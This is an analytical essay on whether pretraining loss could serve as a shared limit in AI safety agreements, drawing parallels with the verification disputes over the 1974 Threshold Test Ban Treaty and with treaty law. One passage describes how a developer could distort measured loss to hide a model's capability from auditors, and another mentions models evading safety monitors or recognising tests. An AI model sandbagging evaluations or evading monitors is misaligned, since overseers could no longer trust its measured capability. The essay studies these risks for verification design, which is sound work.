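A limit on loss would account for more efficient training methods, because they produce a lower loss for the same computation. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by loss and use loss in shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, and that progress on this simple task underlies most advances in AI.

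Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to everything that might come next. Its loss on a text is the average

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. OpenAI reports the same quantity as log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

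Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), OpenAI employees soon explained that this was not yet a specific proposal.

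Loss has some advantages over both compute and capability tests. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can recompute its loss on a fixed text, and no expert has to judge the answers. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

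### Why companies cannot compare loss per token

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the average loss per token even if the model is no better at predicting the text.

Suppose two companies test their models on a passage of 1,000 characters. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, so they predict it equally well, and each has a total loss of 180. Company A divides the passage into 200 tokens and Company B into 250.

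| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 180 | 180 |
| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Loss per character | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B almost at once. It could reduce its total loss only to 175 (0.70 × 250), while Company A could go down to 140 and build a much better predictor. The limit would also give each company a reason to use fewer, longer tokens.

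Dividing by the number of characters removes this difference, and OpenAI employees said the adjustment was easy when they replied to Davidmanheim's objection. The choice of text is harder to agree on. OpenAI measures its models on text from its own codebase, but a model may predict computer code well and other writing less well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a company that knew the test could train its model to do badly on it.

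### What the fall in OpenAI's loss means

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's older model GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.876. Falling from that to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and just over one year at the new rate.

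Researchers disagree about the cause of the fast decline. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the decline should slow once the company has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little held-out text and may not have corrected for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

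Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 that compares loss with two indexes of capability. Loss broke its earlier trend, but the indexes did not accelerate at the same time. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss does not measure.

If the indexes are right, a given fall in loss now goes with a smaller gain in capability than before. Between 2023 and late 2025, that gain grew instead. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on data from either period would probably have been set at the wrong level for the other.

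### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but names three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

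| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3. Similarly, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, a higher loss does not show that a model is harmless.

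Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties, so the two chief scientists agree on this difficulty but differ on how much it matters. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build more capable AI without crossing the limit on loss. If they are right, a limit on pretraining alone would not prevent the danger that concerns them most.

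Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

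Auditors would notice an infinite loss, but a smaller distortion could still hide a model's capability. Suppose a developer makes its model assign 20% of the probability at every step to a token that never occurs. Every correct token receives 80% of its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o. When customers used the model, the developer could ignore the extra token and restore the model's full ability.

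An auditor who could read the training code would probably find this trick too. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about changes that have a legitimate purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or train it on data that makes its predictions worse in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as gaming, and perhaps retrain the model to find out what it can do. This would bring back the dispute over elicitation that the limit was meant to avoid.

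The third drawback is that a limit on loss might lead companies to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which produces progress that the loss cannot measure. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with an index of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures track the danger more directly, but they bring back the difficulties that proponents of proxies want to avoid. METR and Anthropic have already had trouble estimating how much AI speeds up research, and a model that can evade a monitor may also recognise when it is being tested.

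### The computation a company spends on research

Training limits leave a company free to look for better methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, therefore thinks it is crucial to limit AI research as well as training runs, and prefers caps on compute. A company that uses less compute for experiments will usually discover less, whether about pretraining or reinforcement learning.

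Some of the necessary data already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Counting a company's total computing operations is much easier than dividing them by purpose. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night. A study of how to make a model follow instructions may count as safety research but also lead to a more useful product. If AI agents design the experiments, part of the research will look like ordinary use of a model. A limit on total compute would avoid the problem of classifying operations by purpose, but it would also restrict services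 that pose little danger.

California may soon need a rule of this kind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That definition depends on the role people play in the work, which can't be determined by counting computing operations. A cap on the compute available to AI systems that do research would be easier to check, but a company could comply and still leave the main decisions to the AI.

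Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a limit measured in days. According to Faisal, companies that trained a new internal model that advanced the frontier would wait for a set period after training before using it for AI research. Outsiders with access to a company's records could check the dates. Someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, so the limit depends partly on a judgment about capability.

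### Progress that accumulates behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues regard unused progress, or "overhang", as the main reason to prefer other measures to a limit on loss. If an agreement bars a company from training a model below a certain loss but lets it continue its research, the company will accumulate methods it cannot yet use. When the limit ends, or the company breaks it, progress could quickly return to near its original trend. The methods might also leak, or a rival outside the agreement might steal them.

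A simplified example shows how limiting training differs from limiting research. Suppose a company accepts a twelve-month limit on loss and continues its research at the usual pace. At the end it has a year's worth of new methods, and one large training run may be enough to apply them all. Outsiders usually expect such a run to take three or four months, according to gw. If the company instead accepts a cap on research compute that halves the pace of discovery, it ends the year with six months' worth of progress and still has to discover the rest.

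A cap on research compute creates an overhang too. The company may keep buying chips under the cap, or move its existing chips to other work. When it later uses these chips for research, progress may accelerate sharply. But spare chips are easier for an inspector to track than a training method, because they are bulky and stay in place, while a short document is enough to take the method out of the building.

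OpenAI's loss curve may contain an example of the rapid catch-up that Larsen and colleagues fear. If gw is right, a practical obstacle had kept OpenAI from using two years of accumulated research, and the loss began to fall seven times as fast once the company overcame it. No agreement caused that delay, and gw's explanation remains unproved, but it makes such a catch-up more plausible.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposed limit anyway. A temporary delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. The parties might also keep the limit, or lift it gradually. They would be much more favourable to a version that also restricted progress in pretraining methods. That version would reduce the overhang, but inspectors would have to monitor discoveries, which are much harder to observe than training runs.

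### A good measurement of the wrong quantity

Even a perfect count of operations, or a perfectly audited loss, can become a poor guide to danger if the link between the measure and the danger changes. Nesov guesses that new methods have made training about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, when the EU's threshold would no longer cover it.

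Geology caused a similar problem for the proposed magnitude limit, but geology does not change in response to a treaty. AI developers constantly look for ways to get more capability from the resources they have, and a limit would give them more reason to. The link between the limited quantity and capability is therefore likely to weaken fastest where the limit costs companies most.

Proponents can reply that capability tests are also proxies. A virology test measures answers to questions, and its link to the danger of a weapon is uncertain too. Inspectors can at least agree on how many operations a training run used. A cap on operations is also most likely to err by being too loose, since better training methods let a developer do more under the same cap. Negotiators can allow for this by starting with a low cap and lowering it over time, or by restricting research into more efficient training,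 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would.

An agreement can also combine several measures. Pachocki's proposal mentions measurements besides perplexity, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Larsen and colleagues expect an imperfect limit to establish a baseline that the parties can improve, and they think outsiders would probably notice the worst gaming. These are good reasons to use a proxy to decide which models inspectors should examine, because an omission is then easier to correct. They are weaker reasons to adopt a treaty in which a limit on the proxy is the only prohibition and each change requires the consent of rivals.

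Lowering a compute cap on a fixed schedule would avoid repeated negotiations, but the parties would have to forecast the rate of algorithmic progress. If they cut the cap by a factor of three each year and efficiency grows sixfold a year, the cap will be eight times too high after three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the cap will be less than a third of what it should be. The companies hold the best evidence about the rate. Until Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, outsiders had overestimated the computation behind its largest models, and so had underestimated how efficiently the company could train them.

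## Whose new data the other side will accept

A revision helps an agreement only if the parties believe it, and the party with the best data usually has a stake in the result. At Geneva in 1958, Western experts did not want to rely on seismic stations run by a country that might be cheating because, as Richards and Zavales explain, someone at most stations could swap a few wires and reverse the recorded direction of first motion, making an explosion look like an earthquake. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", instead. The two governments discussed possible sites, but by the end of January 1963 the Soviet Union would accept only three boxes and the United States wanted at least seven.

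A sealed box can protect a recording from tampering, but the parties may still disagree about what the recording means. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in this way from 1976 to 1990, over a limit both had already accepted.

### Why legal Soviet tests looked too large

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kt, on July 3, 1974. According to the 1993 article *The politics of verification*, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt when he reached Moscow. His secretary of state then raised the offer to 150 kt because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. American officials thought stations outside the Soviet Union could easily monitor any of these limits. They were right that the stations could detect and identify tests,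 but monitoring a yield limit also requires measuring yield accurately.

American analysts calculated yields with a formula based on explosions in Nevada and on French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle under both places is hot and absorbs much of the P-wave energy. The mantle under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, absorbs less, so an explosion there produces larger waves at distant stations than one of the same yield in Nevada. The United States had a clear warning of the problem in 1965, when it set off an 80 kt explosion called Longshot in Alaska. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kt.

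A Soviet test exactly at the limit shows the size of the error. By the Semipalatinsk formula of 1992, a 150 kt explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or about 6.08. Murphy's Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 470 kt. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use a slightly different Nevada formula for large explosions:

log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

This gives about 450 kt, three times the true yield. To correct the error, analysts subtract a fixed amount from the magnitude before applying the formula. The table shows how the apparent yield of the same 150 kt explosion depends on that amount.

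| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 450 kt |
| 0.20 | 5.88 | 250 kt |
| 0.35 | 5.73 | 160 kt |
| 0.45 | 5.63 | 120 kt |

A correction of about 0.38 gives 150 kt. Evernden and Marsh favoured 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet site in the Arctic.

The US government chose 0.20. Both countries began observing the limit in the spring of 1976, before either had ratified the treaty, and the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests soon reported yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh complain that the government never explained this choice.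 According to the 1993 article, the reviewers were cautious because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

That caution made false accusations more likely. With a correction of 0.20, a Soviet explosion of about 86 kt would, on average, have appeared to reach the 150 kt limit. To avoid suspicion, Soviet weapon designers would have had to stay below roughly 60% of the limit, while American designers could use all of it.

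### The charges of violation

From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the accusations in 1984. Most of the suspiciously large explosions came from a single area of the Semipalatinsk site, which looked like a pattern. The foundation argued that the Carter administration had avoided a confrontation by changing the yield calculation, so that tests formerly estimated at about 300 kt appeared to comply.

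The evidence for this correction was independent of the disputed tests. Longshot had taken place nine years before the treaty, and researchers working for the Defense Department had demonstrated the regional difference in the early 1970s. That independence matters because it is reasonable to distrust a correction that clears a suspect after the fact, as the Americans had distrusted Riznichenko's choice of stations in 1959.

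Evernden and Marsh describe several other ways to check it. The hot mantle under Nevada hardly affects surface waves with a period of 20 seconds, so these provide a separate measure of yield. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves. P-waves also travel more slowly through the hot rock that weakens them, so their arrival times indicate how much they have been weakened. Evernden used arrival times at Semipalatinsk, which Soviet bulletins had published for decades, to calculate a correction of 0.45, give or take 0.02. This estimate relied partly on Soviet data, but Soviet seismologists had started publishing such data long before anyone could have known how it would affect an argument about compliance.

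The official correction also conflicted with American intelligence. According to Evernden and Marsh, the intelligence agencies believed that new Soviet missile warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kt. Before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union set off five very large explosions of similar size at Novaya Zemlya. A correction of 0.20 gave yields of 600 to 800 kt for these explosions, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.40 gave 300 to 500 kt, as expected if the Soviet Union had tested the new warheads at full yield.

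Some of the best evidence in the Soviet Union's favor came from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no obvious interest in clearing it. Michael May of Livermore wrote that internal documents showed no evidence of Soviet cheating on the treaty, and the laboratory's director told Congress the same in 1985.

Small violations are harder to rule out. Even with a correction of 0.45, five of the largest Soviet tests had an average calculated yield of about 175 kt. Evernden and Marsh expected details of the local rock to explain this, but conceded that nobody had yet shown that they did. The 1993 article points out that the high readings were within the expected random scatter. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly. The data are therefore good evidence against the 300 kt tests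 that worried the accusers, but weaker evidence that every Soviet test stayed below 150 kt.

### How officials used the uncertainty

Officials described their yield estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of an explosion with a true yield of 150 kt would fall between 75 and 300 kt. In 1987 a Defense Department official told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might have been as large as 300 kt. Other testimony covered the military value of tests at 300 to 450 kt, as if the Soviet Union could safely carry them out within the margin of error.

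A country planning to cheat could not rely on that margin. A 300 kt explosion had less than a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to be 150 kt or smaller, and the same chance of appearing to be 600 kt or larger. A 200 kt explosion might look like 250 kt. The government's range of error fairly described one method, but it greatly exaggerated the opportunity to cheat.

The range would also have been narrower if analysts had combined different kinds of waves. If n methods have independent random errors, each with an uncertainty factor of K, the factor for their average is

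F = K^(1/√n)

With K = 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This works only for random errors. A wrong correction for geology shifts every P-wave estimate in the same direction, however many stations record the explosion. To remove that error, analysts needed the true yields of some Soviet tests.

The government eventually revised its method. In May 1986 the seismologist Paul Richards told a House intelligence subcommittee that it had recently adopted the main conclusion of a report Evernden wrote in 1977. Censors removed some words before releasing the testimony, so Evernden and Marsh had to guess at part of that sentence. The accusations continued. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency testified that the evidence for likely violations had become stronger. When members of Congress asked for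 his reasoning, he replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, treating a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violations.

### Each side measures the other's explosion

To allow calibration, the treaty's protocol required each country to reveal the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately, even though ratification would have provided the data they found lacking. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after they had begun to observe the treaty's limit.

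President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the verification rules and use CORRTEX, an American method for measuring yield. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. The faster the shock wave expands, the larger the yield. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt in familiar kinds of rock. But near 150 kt, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate by about 50 kt.

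In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the American one. According to press reports quoted in the 1993 article, CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, which was the planned yield. The American ambassador to the testing talks said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

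The high reading was within CORRTEX's claimed margin of error even if the true yield was well below 150 kt, so it does not discredit the method. But the American government was now asking for the benefit of the doubt that it had denied the Soviet Union. The difference was that in Nevada both sides could examine the test conditions, and the Soviet government had no interest in exaggerating the result.

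Later data suggested that ordinary seismology could have been about as accurate. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A distant Norwegian station had recorded weak signals from four of them, and its measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%. Four explosions are a small sample, and the yields came from the accused party. Still, the station had recorded the waves before the yields were published, so Soviet scientists could not have adjusted the recordings, and inventing yields to fit them would have been difficult.

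The US government did not release the yield of the Soviet explosion in the joint experiment, or the yields of five earlier tests that Moscow had supplied. According to the 1993 article, the Soviet Union had given permission to release them. A former American ambassador said the talks had produced no agreement on release. After the Soviet Union dissolved, a lawsuit over the data ended without a decision on publication. The US government also kept the constants in its yield formula secret. Outsiders who wanted to judge the accusations therefore had to reconstruct both the formula and the correction.

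In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and reported only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on September 25. According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, with measurements in the ground, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections.

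It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the measurements. The Cold War was ending, and an administration that wanted better relations had less reason to keep accusing Moscow. The 1993 article argues that opponents of a complete test ban had used the dispute to delay one. It quotes Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Defense Department post, as saying that colleagues regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". The method needs a hole drilled beside a known explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests, and working on it took time away from preparing a complete ban. One of the article's two authors took part in the dispute himself, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around Semipalatinsk in 1986. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, which makes his account of the tactic more credible.

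### A shared network and a false alarm

A neutral body might have prevented some of this. In 1962 Britain and the United States offered a draft comprehensive ban that included an international commission with four members from the West, four from the East and seven from non-aligned countries. Richards and Zavales explain that the commission would have set standards for calibrating and operating the whole monitoring system. The Soviet Union rejected the draft because it also required on-site inspections.

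In a later, less ambitious form of cooperation, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments then used in the monitoring system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban. Daley cites the Group as evidence that rivals can test methods together before they reach a political agreement. Working before an agreement gave it an advantage over the 1959 working group, whose members knew which side each statistical choice would help. Such cooperation has limits, though, since Washington was accusing Moscow of violations during much of the Group's work. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

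The new network soon helped a country under suspicion. On August 16, 1997, stations recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya. Two days earlier, the United States had observed activity there that resembled preparations for a nuclear test. *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) describes the American response. Analysts first located the event with data from only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and somebody entered the position of an old nuclear test. On August 18, the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a test, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador.

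The international network's data centre placed the event well offshore within hours. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. But two months after the event, a White House official still called its origin ambiguous. In November the CIA conceded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site, but would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

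The United States did not own the network, so its allies could check the charge and reject it. A Russian scientist told Sykes that the same accusation at the height of the Cold War would have led to a serious escalation. Yet even with the shared data, the American government did not withdraw the charge promptly, and two years later the Senate was not persuaded that the treaty was verifiable.

During the Senate debate of October 1999, opponents of the treaty cited reports of two suspected Russian tests the month before. Norwegian seismologists had detected no event from the Russian site on September 23, the date of one of the suspected tests. Sykes calculates that any explosion that day must have been smaller than about one ton, or about 15 tons if Russia had used a large cavity to muffle it. Senator Trent Lott, the majority leader, argued that this kind of muffling, called decoupling, could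 make a 70 kt test look like one of 1 kt. Two days earlier, the two main American societies of seismologists and geophysicists had stated that such concealment was credible only up to a few kilotons, and only for countries with long experience of testing. Nobody in the Senate challenged Lott's claim. The only witness to testify specifically on verification was a CIA official, who spoke in a closed session.

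Sykes favoured the treaty and had helped negotiate the 1974 limit, so he is not a neutral source on the debate. The detection thresholds are easier to check than his account of the senators' motives, and they support his main point that the Senate had better evidence than it used.

### Redacted evidence about Anthropic

Seismic waves cross borders, so university researchers could dispute the American estimates without anyone's permission. But most data on the pace of AI research inside a company never leave the company, so outsiders can study them only on terms the company accepts.

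METR worked under such terms when it assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From August 12 to October 29, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the work. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

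METR estimates that Anthropic's capability index has recently grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of a sustained doubling could depend on these choices.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Adding more of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

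Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

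METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence. They have some reason to do so. METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply confirm their expectations. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

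Anthropic and METR did not fully agree even after Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

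A single evaluator with access to several companies could at least compare them using the same methods. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents. If those companies made an agreement, each could learn from the evaluator whether the others had complied, without seeing their research.

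A rival government would be much harder to satisfy. China would have to accept an American evaluator's judgment of evidence that an American company had withheld to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which could reassure American legislators but would not reassure Beijing. Daley suggests a panel trusted by both sides that would keep the methods and raw evidence confidential but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. He also wants its members to agree on the threats in advance, disclose their funding and have others replicate their work. He concedes the panel would be useless if either side distrusted its members or feared they would leak what they saw.

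### What the four views expect

People who would limit an agreement to what can be measured reliably expect rivals to reject each other's revisions. They can cite the fourteen years of argument over the 150 kt limit. But officials had chosen that limit believing it would be easy to monitor, so requiring reliable measurement gives little protection if "reliable" means only that tests can be detected and identified. Negotiators who applied the requirement strictly would have demanded the yields of several Soviet tests before signing.

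Those who would sign early and revise later expect new data to be easier to accept when it comes through a regular procedure. The 1974 treaty is a weak test of this because its data exchange could not begin until ratification. Its history is better evidence that the exchange should start as soon as the parties begin to observe the limit. It also suggests that the power to revise an estimate should not belong to one party's military, as it did in 1977.

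A treaty designed to tolerate error would state how far a measurement may exceed the limit, and how often, before a party can allege a violation. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought an occasional excess would bring little military advantage. Later administrations had measurements at least as good but treated the same uncertainty as a serious flaw. An explicit rule would have made that change of position harder, provided the parties had also agreed on how to correct for geology, since a wide margin does not help if every reading is too high.

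Supporters of an easily measured proxy would have set the limit as a seismic magnitude recorded at agreed stations. Neither side could then have argued about how to convert magnitude to yield, although the same magnitude would have allowed larger explosions in Nevada than at Semipalatinsk. With a limit on training compute, a rival would still have to trust the developer's records of how many operations it used.

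The joint experiment coincided with an improvement in relations, so the test-ban history cannot show whether a rival will accept good data during a hostile period. A better test would be a case where a government accepted a revision that hurt its own position while relations were still bad.

AI researchers could study part of the question sooner with their own version of a calibration explosion. A third party could train several models, some with a harmless skill and some without it, and give all of them to evaluators from rival countries. Each team would have to commit to its methods and say what results would change its mind before testing began. If the teams correctly identified which models had the skill, a later disagreement about a real model would be harder to dismiss as a fault in the tests. But a clear result may not be enough, as the comparison of seismographs in Oklahoma showed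 in 1959. The exercise would be informative only if governments left their evaluators free to report an unwelcome result.

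## Whether changed science releases a party from its obligations

Two governments may accept the same new data and still disagree about whether it cancels the agreement or only calls for new terms. International law strongly favours the second view. It allows a state to escape a treaty because of a mistaken belief or a changed situation, but only on conditions that a wrong scientific estimate seldom meets.

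### Error and changed circumstances

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980) sets out the conditions for releasing a party from its treaty obligations. The United States never ratified the convention, but courts and governments treat most of these rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified it.

Suppose the three nuclear powers had signed a comprehensive test ban in September 1958. They rely on the Geneva experts' 5 kt lower limit for reliable identification, and the treaty requires inspectors to visit every unidentified event of at least that size. A few weeks later, data from the Hardtack II tests raise the limit to about 20 kt, and the United States wants to be released from the treaty.

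Article 48 allows a state to invoke an error about a fact that it assumed to exist when it signed, if that fact was an essential basis of its consent. The United States could probably meet both conditions. The strength of the waves from a 5 kt explosion was a physical fact in 1958, even though nobody had measured it well, and the governments had taken the experts' report as the technical basis for their talks. A failed forecast, such as a prediction that better instruments would appear within five years, would not meet the first condition, because it would not be an error about something that existed at the time of signing.

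The exceptions to Article 48 would defeat the American plea. Under the text reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, a state cannot rely on an error if its own conduct contributed to it or if the circumstances put the state "on notice of a possible error". The 1958 estimate came largely from one American explosion, and Bethe and Brown had warned in writing how tentative their scaling rule was.

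The International Court of Justice applied a similar exception to a mistaken map in 1962. France and Siam had agreed in 1904 that part of their border would follow a watershed, but French officers drew a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Siam accepted the map and did not object for decades. Thailand, formerly Siam, later pleaded error, but the Court rejected the plea, partly because the Siamese officials who saw the map were qualified to notice the mistake.

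Scientists who disclose an estimate's uncertainty therefore weaken any later plea of error by their own government. The plea would hardly be available for AI evaluations, since developers publish long lists of their tests' limitations.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach.

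In the 1958 example, the United States would have failed to show that the extent of its obligations had changed enough to release it. Its main duty would have been to stop testing, and the Hardtack II data did not make that harder. The data only reduced American confidence that the Soviet Union was also complying. The Soviet Union would have had a better case, because the data could have multiplied the number of inspections by fifteen or more. Under a fixed quota of three inspections, neither side would have had a case.

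Article 62 also would not help much if the danger turned out to be smaller. A country that had agreed to cap training compute might learn that the prohibited models were harmless. The cap would then be pointless, but no more burdensome than before.

Nor is it easy to call a scientific revision unforeseen, since a treaty that provides for scientific reviews openly expects revisions.

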